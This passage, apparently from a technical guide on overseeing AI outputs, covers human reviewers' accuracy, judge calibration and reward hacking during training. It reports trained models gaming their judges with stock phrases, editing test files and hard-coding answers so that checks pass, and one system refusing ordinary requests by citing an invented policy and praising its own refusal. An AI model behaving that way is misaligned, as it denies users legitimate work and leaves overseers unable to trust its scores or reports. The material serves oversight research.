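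In the 2022 sandwiching experiment, people who chatted with a model scored higher than both the model alone and people working unaided. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the data and found that on general knowledge questions, people who went beyond a single exchange with the model were less likely to be right. They suggest that participants may have answered for themselves when they knew the answer and copied the model when they didn't. That can be enough to beat both baselines, even if the person never checks the model's answers. Suppose a person knows 30% of the answers and the model is right on 70% of the questions, including 70% of those the person doesn't know. If the person answers the questions they know and copies the model on the rest, they score 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.70, or 79%. The advantage over the model alone disappears once the model correctly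 answers every question the person can.

Recchia and colleagues then ran two studies with questions on surgery, law and the invented language Lojban, topics chosen so that few participants would know the answers. Every question had two options, and participants knew that the model was usually but not always right. In the first study, 192 people chatted with the model for about seven minutes per question. In the second, 106 paid freelancers read the model's answer to each of 48 questions and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online.

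| | Person alone | Person with the model | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| First study | 55% | 71% | 75% |
| Second study | 73% (ten people, with web search) | 73% to 74% | 75% |

Reviewers with help did not beat the model in either study. Half of the freelancers also got a list of questions to research, written by the same model, but the list did not help them. The ten people who worked without the model did about as well as those who had it, though ten is a small group. Two of the ten scored higher than all 106 freelancers.

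The models in these studies date from 2023, and a newer one would make fewer mistakes and probably explain the remaining ones more convincingly. Recchia and colleagues cite a review by Vaccaro and colleagues that fits the same pattern. Across 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023, people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to beat both when the people were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the people were worse.

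Expertise seems to matter when people review work with a model's help. The DeepFact specialists, who worked in their own fields and could check the model's evidence, did better in their first audit than either they or the model had done alone. But contractors who looked for bugs with a model's help caught only about as many as the model did on its own.

### What reviewers catch and what they wrongly overturn

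An overall score of 71% conceals two kinds of mistake. In the first study by Recchia and colleagues, the model was right on exactly three of each person's four questions, and they report 72 cases in which someone answered correctly although the model was wrong. The other counts follow from the overall accuracy:

| | Model right (576 answers) | Model wrong (192 answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Person agreed with the model, or was undecided where it was wrong | about 473 | 120 |
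| Person disagreed, or was undecided where it was right | about 103 | 72 |

Reviewers caught about 38% of the wrong answers and failed to accept about 18% of the right ones. Because right answers were three times as common as wrong ones, the right answers they failed to accept outnumbered the wrong answers they caught.

Even the 38% overstates how well reviewers did. In 20 of the 72 cases, the model changed its mind during the conversation and argued for the right answer. In a few others, the reviewer had clicked the wrong option or learned nothing useful. In the remaining 40, about a fifth of the wrong answers, the reviewer caught the model contradicting itself or worked out the answer by questioning it.

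Seeing the model's answer made people more confident in it, even when it was wrong. On average, the odds they gave to the answer rose by a factor of about 4.5 when it was right and 2.2 when it was wrong, so they could tell the difference to some extent. Showing people arguments for both options first reduced this effect and helped them catch more of the model's mistakes, although their overall accuracy did not improve significantly.

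After researching the questions online, the freelancers in the second study were more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones. This was true even of a group that earned an extra $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues suspect that people grew more confident whenever they found support for any part of the model's explanation. A wrong answer can contain many true statements, so checking them one by one may make the answer more convincing.

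One remedy is to collect the person's judgement before they see the model's. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) analyses a procedure in which a person and an AI judge each case separately, and a second person decides when they disagree. If people are right with probability h, the AI with probability a, and their errors are independent, the procedure is right with probability

ha + h²(1 − a) + h(1 − h)a

The first term covers cases in which the first person and the AI are both right. The other two cover disagreements that the second person settles correctly. With h = 0.70 and a = 0.75, the result is 80.5%, better than either a person or the AI alone. With h = 0.55, as in the first study, it is 67%, below the 75% the team would get by always accepting the AI's answer. When the AI is right 75% of the time, people have to be right at least 63% of the time for the procedure to do better than the AI alone.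 The procedure therefore helps only with work that reviewers can at least partly check.

### Ability to see errors and readiness to object

If reviewers miss most errors, either they can't see them or they see something odd and don't object. **Signal detection theory**, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals, separates the two. Let H be the share of wrong outputs that a reviewer rejects and F the share of right outputs that the same reviewer rejects. (In the terms used for model judges, H is the specificity and F is one minus the sensitivity.) Then

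d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. **Sensitivity**, d′, is the reviewer's ability to tell wrong outputs from right ones. It differs from the judge's sensitivity defined earlier. The **criterion**, c, is how much evidence the reviewer needs before objecting.

Suppose three people each review 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are wrong:

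| Reviewer | Wrong outputs rejected | Right outputs rejected | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 84 of 100 | 144 of 900 | 84% | 2.0 | 0 |
| B | 50 of 100 | 21 of 900 | 93% | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| C | 50 of 100 | 144 of 900 | 81% | 1.0 | 0.5 |

B and C both miss half of the errors but need different help. B tells right outputs from wrong ones as well as A does but objects less readily, so B might match A's results if told to be stricter. If C became strict enough to catch 84 errors, C would also reject half of the right outputs. C needs better evidence, more training or easier material.

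B has the highest accuracy, but whether B is the best reviewer depends on what the mistakes cost. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the standard rule for the best threshold:

β = (share of outputs that are right / share that are wrong) × (V₁ + C₁) / (V₂ + C₂)

V₁ is the value of accepting a right output, C₁ the harm of rejecting one, V₂ the value of catching a wrong output and C₂ the harm of missing one. When the evidence follows two bell curves of equal width, as the formulas for d′ and c assume, the best criterion is c = ln(β) / d′. In this example, nine outputs are right for every one that is wrong. If both kinds of mistake matter equally, β is 9 and the best c is about 1.1, close to B's criterion. If missing a wrong output matters nine times as much as rejecting a right one, β is 1 and the best c is 0, which is A's criterion.

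Real tests often contain only a few errors. A reviewer who catches 5 out of 5 has an H of 1, and z(1) is infinite. The usual fix is to add half a success and half a failure, which turns 5/5 into 5.5/6, or about 92%.

For the first study by Recchia and colleagues, the formulas give a d′ and a c of about 0.6 each. These are rough estimates because they pool people and questions that surely differed. With a d′ that low and a model that is right 75% of the time, the best criterion would be about 1.8. Reviewers using it would accept nearly everything, and their accuracy would be about 75%, the same as the model's. Telling reviewers to be more or less trusting therefore could not have made them a useful check, and they needed a better way to see the errors.

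According to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), signs of a problem have to be available to the reviewer in time, and the reviewer has to be able to notice them. A critic's counterexample provides such a sign, unlike a warning that "the AI can make mistakes".

The way a system presents its work can also shift reviewers' criterion, the amount of evidence they require, without changing what they are able to see. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) compared showing people a recommendation with helping them weigh the evidence for each possibility. The recommendation shifted their criterion, but measures of accuracy and reliance did not reveal the shift. Helping them weigh the evidence left their criterion about where it was without AI. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) applies the same analysis to model overseers and reports that showing them a record of the steps behind a recommendation shifts their criterion.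 A developer who saw only a change in accuracy couldn't tell whether the overseer had become better at distinguishing good work from bad or just more likely to reject work.

### Whether success on known answers carries over

Every experiment here used questions with known answers, because otherwise nobody could have scored the results. Researchers disagree about how much they can infer from these results about how the methods will perform on questions without known answers, which are the questions the methods are meant for.

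Burns and colleagues argue that these experiments with weak and strong models let researchers make progress now, before systems surpass human experts, using any task and any pair of models. If a strong model already represents whether code does what the user wanted, the supervisor only has to draw out that information. A method that does this on many checkable tasks might also do it on tasks that reviewers cannot check.

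One objection is that applying test results from tasks with known answers to tasks with unknown answers assumes that the errors are similar. Suppose a review procedure catches 90% of errors in tests, but 40% of errors on real tasks are of a kind that never appeared in the tests, and the procedure catches only 10% of those. If it still catches 90% of the rest, it catches 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 10%, or 58%, of errors on real tasks. More tests of the same kind would only make the 90% estimate more precise.

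Burns and colleagues give two reasons why the errors might differ. Future models will probably have learned a lot about how people judge things, so they may imitate human mistakes more easily than today's large models imitate a small model's mistakes. Today's models were also trained on a great deal of expert human writing, which may make expert-level answers easier to draw out than knowledge that no person has written down. Recchia and colleagues add that many of their successful reviewers looked for contradictions, a method that would fail against a model that was consistently wrong or deliberately deceptive.

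The case for transfer would be stronger if a method fixed in advance worked on subjects that researchers had not used to develop it, with harder questions and wider gaps in ability. Researchers would need to vary the difficulty of the questions as well as the models. Recchia and colleagues point out that when a study gives stronger judges the same questions, they may do better simply because they know more of the answers. It would also help if the method still worked against a model trained to mislead the reviewers.

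The most direct test would use questions that nobody can answer yet. For example, reviewers could record their verdicts on an experiment's likely result, and researchers could score those verdicts when the result came in. Even this test would cover only questions that eventually get an answer, and those may be easier than the rest.

Evidence against transfer would include accuracy that falls steadily as questions get harder, methods that work only on the data used to develop them, and new kinds of error that reviewers miss. The first two have already appeared to some extent. Weak-to-strong students often fell below their supervisors on damaged images, and the Claude agents' methods lost much of their advantage on code and showed no clear benefit on a production model. Debate has helped some judges with current models, but Elasky and colleagues describe its use on work that a computer can't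 check as a hypothesis. Transfer may still be possible, but these results suggest that a developer should trust a method only on tasks close to those where it has worked, and extend that range gradually, checking a sample at each step by whatever slower means are available.

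## Rechecking when a system changes or is trained against its judge

A judge's error rates describe how it did on one set of outputs at one time. They can go out of date when the system's outputs change, when somebody changes the judge, or when developers train the system to score well with that judge.

### New outputs and new judges

A judge can get worse at catching mistakes when the system it grades changes, even if the judge stays the same. Suppose a judge catches 90% of a chatbot's calculation errors but only 20% of its invented citations, and the chatbot makes no other kinds of mistake. If the next version is better at arithmetic, so that calculation errors fall from 80% of its mistakes to 20%, the judge's specificity (the share of wrong answers it rejects) falls from 76% to 34%. This is one reason it is risky to reuse a calibration set across systems.

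A judge consists of a model, its instructions, an output format and a program that reads the verdict, and changing any of these can change the judge's error rates. Wahi had a judge rate the quality of 54 directories of code. With the same rubric, asking the judge to write its reasons before its score, instead of after, raised its exact agreement with the reference scores from 42.6% to 51.9%. The company that provides the model may also update it. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, picked GPT-4.1 over Gemini 2.5 as a benchmark judge because its clearer versioning made results easier to reproduce.

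An overseer can test a new judge without collecting new labels by running it and the old judge on the same calibration set. This test can't detect a change in the system's outputs, because the set contains only outputs from before the change.

### How training exploits a judge's mistakes

In **reinforcement learning**, a model writes several answers to a question, a judge scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. If the judge is wrong about an answer, training reinforces the mistake. Here is an invented example:

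1. The judge makes some errors in the system's favour. It passes 5% of ordinary wrong answers but 90% of wrong answers that end with "I have double-checked this".
2. At first only 1% of wrong answers end that way, so a test before training puts the judge's specificity at 94%.
3. Those few answers score well, and training makes the phrase more common.
4. Eventually 80% of wrong answers contain it, and the judge's specificity is 27%. If the judge passes 95% of correct answers and the system's true accuracy stays at 60%, its pass rate rises from 59% to 86%.

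Researchers call this **reward hacking**. Quality can also fall, for example if the system learns to write the phrase instead of doing the work.

Training doesn't necessarily find the flaw that fools a judge most often. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) multiplied how often a system produced each kind of worthless answer by how often the judge accepted it. A flaw that the judge accepts 90% of the time yields little reward if the system produces it once in 10,000 answers. One that the judge accepts 30% of the time yields over 30 times as much if the system produces it once in 100. The researchers ran 36 main training runs with seven judges and used a rule-based checker, hidden from training, to establish which answers were right. Exploitation appeared in 12 runs. The first flaw to spread had the highest product in all 12 but the highest acceptance rate in only 6.

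The prediction covers only the first flaw, and in several runs another flaw later became dominant. Lyu and colleagues also used a small model and had to plant the worthless answers in its training examples, because without those answers they saw no exploitation within 300 steps.

### The 2022 experiment with a proxy and a gold standard

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements of this effect in language models. They used **reward models**, which score an answer by predicting how much people would like it. One large reward model served as the "gold" standard and labelled pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller proxy models on those labels, then optimised a system against a proxy and tracked how the gold model scored the system's answers.

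The simplest method was **best-of-n selection**, in which the system writes n answers and the proxy picks its favourite. Gao and colleagues measured how far this moves the outputs from their starting point with the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions:

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

With d as the square root of KL, the gain in gold score followed the curve

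gain = d(α − βd)

Here α is the initial rate of improvement and β measures how quickly the proxy's errors erode it. The gain peaks at d = α/2β. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the curve looks like this:

| Answers to choose from | d | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The researchers chose the formula from data on up to 1,000 answers, then tested it on up to 60,000. Proxies that were larger or trained on more labels did less damage.

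Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to the outputs drifting away from the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy will keep giving longer answers higher scores after extra length has stopped helping. Random noise in the proxy can't explain the fall because, under simple assumptions, selecting on quality plus noise still improves quality, only more slowly than the proxy's score suggests.

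Fresh labels should therefore help. For reinforcement learning, the fitted curve was d(α − β ln d). If developers split the distance d into k equal rounds and train a new proxy before each one, each round contributes (d/k)(α − β ln(d/k)), and the total is the original gain plus βd ln k. This assumes that α and β stay the same in every round, which the researchers did not test.

The gold standard was itself a 6-billion-parameter model, so the experiment measured how far one model's scores diverged from another's and could not reveal errors the two shared. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment also left out any gap between the labels and what people want.

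A follow-up has the same limitation, with a 70-billion-parameter model as the gold standard. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far developers should optimise when they have M labelled comparisons. In their mathematical model, the gain can't exceed

σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

where K is the permitted KL divergence, σ is the spread of quality among answers, and p is the share of possible answers that suit a given question. Once K passes the logarithm, further optimisation can't raise this limit. More labels raise it slowly. If pM grows from 1,000 to 10,000, the logarithm goes from 7.6 to 9.9 and the limit rises by only 14%.

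### Training with rubrics and model judges

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found the same rise and fall with current methods. They trained a model on medical questions, with GPT-4o-mini scoring each answer against a rubric. Every 20 training steps, that judge and a stronger one, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded answers to a separate set of questions. Both judges' scores rose at first. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by about 22 points from its peak.

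Yang and colleagues point out that a constant bias in either judge could not make one score fall while the other rises. But they acknowledge that the scores alone can't rule out that the stronger judge's errors changed along with the answers. To keep any single criterion from always being worth exploiting, they leave a random part of the rubric out of the reward at each step. Dropping about half the criteria raised the late science score from 50.4% to 57.4%, but that run's score still fell 16 points from its peak.

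A better training judge helps more. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compared a weak judge with a strong one. Before training, the weak judge agreed with a panel of three leading models on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while the strong judge agreed with the panel on 92% of both. Every 25 steps during training, the researchers counted the criteria that the training judge had newly credited but all three panel models rejected.

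| | Weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) | Strong judge (GPT-OSS-120B) |
|---|---|---|
| Medical | 39%, rising to 65% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| Science | 63%, rising to 75% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

Even the strong judge could not make up for a poor rubric. On medical questions, the panel preferred the trained model's answers for 86% of prompts when it used the rubric. Without the rubric, it preferred the untrained model's answers for 78%. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded answers for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and 9% penalised faults. The trained model's answers became more complete but also longer and less accurate. Because all these verdicts came from models, some of the preference for the untrained model could be a shared bias toward shorter answers.

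A system can train for a long time before it starts exploiting its judge. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave a judge a known bias, a bonus for a feature such as self-praise or certain words, so they could compare its scores with and without the bonus. The system learned to exploit the bias in six of eight settings, starting between steps 68 and 478. A single check at step 100 would have caught only two of the six. Exploitation tended to start earlier when the rewarded feature had often accompanied good answers at the beginning of training. The system never exploited the bias in the other two settings, perhaps because it rarely produced the feature.

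### A gold judge that was fooled too

All these experiments used another model as the held-out standard, and Liu and colleagues found a way this can fail. They trained small judges to imitate a larger gold judge, gpt-oss-120b, and then trained systems against the small ones. A small judge's agreement with the gold judge did not predict whether systems trained with it would earn high gold scores. One judge that gave scores without reasoning had an alpha of 0.88, yet every system trained with judges of that type earned poor gold scores. A smaller judge that reasoned first had an alpha of 0.86, and systems trained with it earned high gold scores.

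When the researchers then read the answers, they found that one of the high-scoring systems was refusing ordinary requests, such as a short essay on good habits. It cited an invented policy against such requests and added a note praising its own refusal. The gold judge kept giving these answers high marks even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to describe the trick. In a separate creative writing test, GPT-4.1 as judge preferred the system's output to Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90% of the time.

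The small judges had learned from the gold judge's written reasoning, so the gold judge was not fully independent of training. When the researchers trained judges without that reasoning, the systems no longer fooled the gold judge. But the systems that had fooled the gold judge also fooled GPT-4.1, which had played no part in training. A held-out model judge can therefore help detect a decline, but a high score from it doesn't rule one out. People also need to read some of the outputs, especially the highest-scoring ones.

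### Training on executable tests

Systems can also exploit tests. In *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026), models had to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. They could edit both the solution file and the test file, and the reward depended only on whether the test passed. The researchers checked the arithmetic separately and did not use that result in training. Two of eight models learned to cheat during reinforcement learning.

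Several of the other models learned to cheat after the researchers first trained them on about 15,600 solutions from a stronger model. The researchers had followed the common practice of keeping every solution that passed the test. Filtering with the same test that supplies the reward can't remove solutions that fool it, so the 1.2% that had cheated stayed in. One model that hadn't cheated before then did so on 96% of problems, although another never learned to.

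Real training data contains such examples too. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) examined 873 solutions that developers had used to train a coding model. All had passed their tests but differed from the reference fix. Rajan ran each solution and its reference on extra inputs, and a model reviewed the differences. The model judged 6.9% of the solutions wrong, compared with 5.4% in a second dataset. No person checked these verdicts, and two other model reviews put the first figure between 6.4% and 10.5%.

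Repairs to tasks also need testing. When a language model wrote new tests to close gaps in some tasks, 61.9% of its tests rejected the reference fix. A model judge reported that seven tasks were repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one.

Cheating doesn't always inflate the final result. *X-Coder* (2026) reports that, of 700 programs read from its trained model, 60 were attempts to game the tests, mostly by hard-coding the sample answers. Of these, 59 failed all the hidden tests, and the other also contained a correct solution. The hidden tests kept these attempts from raising the benchmark score, but errors in the training tests could still have affected what the model learned.

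### Fixed checks that can overrule a judge

Wahi argues that a model judge should advise and that fixed rules should determine the final decision. In Wahi's system, one model proposes changes to a prompt and another reviews them. A change goes ahead only if the reviewer approves it and it passes a set of mechanical checks, which the reviewer can't overrule. The system then runs the cases again and keeps the change only if the pass rate doesn't fall.

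One incident shows why this is sensible. An early version of the software replaced a judge's whole rubric with a placeholder. The judge's replies no longer contained scores, so the program that read them filled in 3 out of 5 every time. Because the human scores were mostly near the middle, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the software chose the broken prompt. A simple check that every reply contained a score would have prevented this choice.

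Over about fifty rounds, the rules blocked or reversed 13 changes. The reviewer had approved six of these, but they lowered the pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. However, fixed checks catch only the faults that someone anticipated. In some of Wahi's test sets, a model judge also decides whether each case passes, so the final rule still depends on that judge.

Wahi acknowledges that the ground truth has the same weakness. Senior engineers scored only 15 of the 54 code directories. A model tuned to match them labelled the other 39, because there would otherwise have been no benchmark. After tuning on the 15, the judge matched 80% of the engineers' scores but only 51.9% of the scores for all 54 directories, which implies that it matched about 41% of the model's labels for the other 39. The judge could have overfitted to the 15 directories, or the labelling model could score differently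 from the engineers. Having engineers score a random sample of the 39 would help distinguish these explanations.

### A recheck plan

The most important part of a recheck plan is a standard that the developer doesn't use for training or for choosing between versions. Choosing the version with the best score favours lucky results. Suppose 20 versions of a system are all 80% accurate and a developer tests each on the same 100 questions. If their errors are unrelated, the highest score will be about 87% on average. The developer can use one held-out set to decide when to stop training, but needs another to report how good the chosen version is. Public benchmarks are a poor choice for the second set because, as Land and Bikel note, releasing a benchmark can shape later training data and model selection.

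The held-out set also has to be large enough. Wahi's largest had 19 cases, and the score on it rose by 10.5 points when the training score rose by 11.1. Wahi treats this as evidence of real improvement, but 10.5 points amounts to only two cases.

The second part is a fresh random sample of the system's current outputs, including ones the judge passed. People should label it without seeing the judge's verdicts. A project can do this on a regular schedule and also whenever one of these events occurs:

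| Trigger | What to do |
|---|---|
| The judge's model, instructions, output format or verdict-reading program changes | Run the old and new judges on the same calibration set and read the items on which they differ |
| Developers release a new version of the system | Label fresh outputs and measure the judge's sensitivity and specificity again |
| New kinds of users or tasks appear | Sample those cases separately |
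| Developers train the system against the judge | Check the held-out standard throughout training, as often as every 20 or 25 steps |
| The judge's score rises but the held-out score doesn't, or answers suddenly become longer or more alike | Pause training and read the highest-scoring outputs |

Results should be reported separately for each type of case. If a system improves from 90% to 95% on 900 routine questions but falls from 80% to 50% on 100 questions about drug doses, its overall accuracy still rises from 89% to 90.5%. In the experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues, a gain in completeness similarly masked a loss of accuracy in a single rubric score.

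### When a check finds no errors

A recheck that finds no errors doesn't prove that there are none. If a share p of all outputs are wrong, the probability that n random outputs are all correct is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n, which is called the **rule of three**. After 300 random checks with no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1%. With one error, the limit rises to about 1.6%.

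The limit applies only to the population the sample came from. If 30 of the 300 outputs concerned drug doses, the limit for drug doses is 3/30, or about 10%. A new version of the system also needs its own 300 checks.

The rule assumes that the checker would have recognised every error. If the checker catches only a share s of them, each check finds an error with probability s × p instead of p. The limit then applies to s × p, so

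p ≤ 3 / (s × n)

If the checker catches only half of all errors, the limit on the error rate doubles from 1% to 2%, and bringing it back to 1% would take 600 clean checks. That catch rate is realistic, judging by how the DeepFact specialists did on planted errors. If the checker never notices a certain kind of error, no number of clean checks limits how common that kind is.

The catch rate, s, is an estimate. If a checker found 10 of 20 planted errors, the 95% interval for s runs from about 30% to 70%, and at 30% the limit is 3.3%. The limit may be higher still if natural errors are harder to spot than planted ones. If developers train the system on the checker's approvals, it may learn to make the errors that the checker misses, so they need to measure the catch rate again after training.
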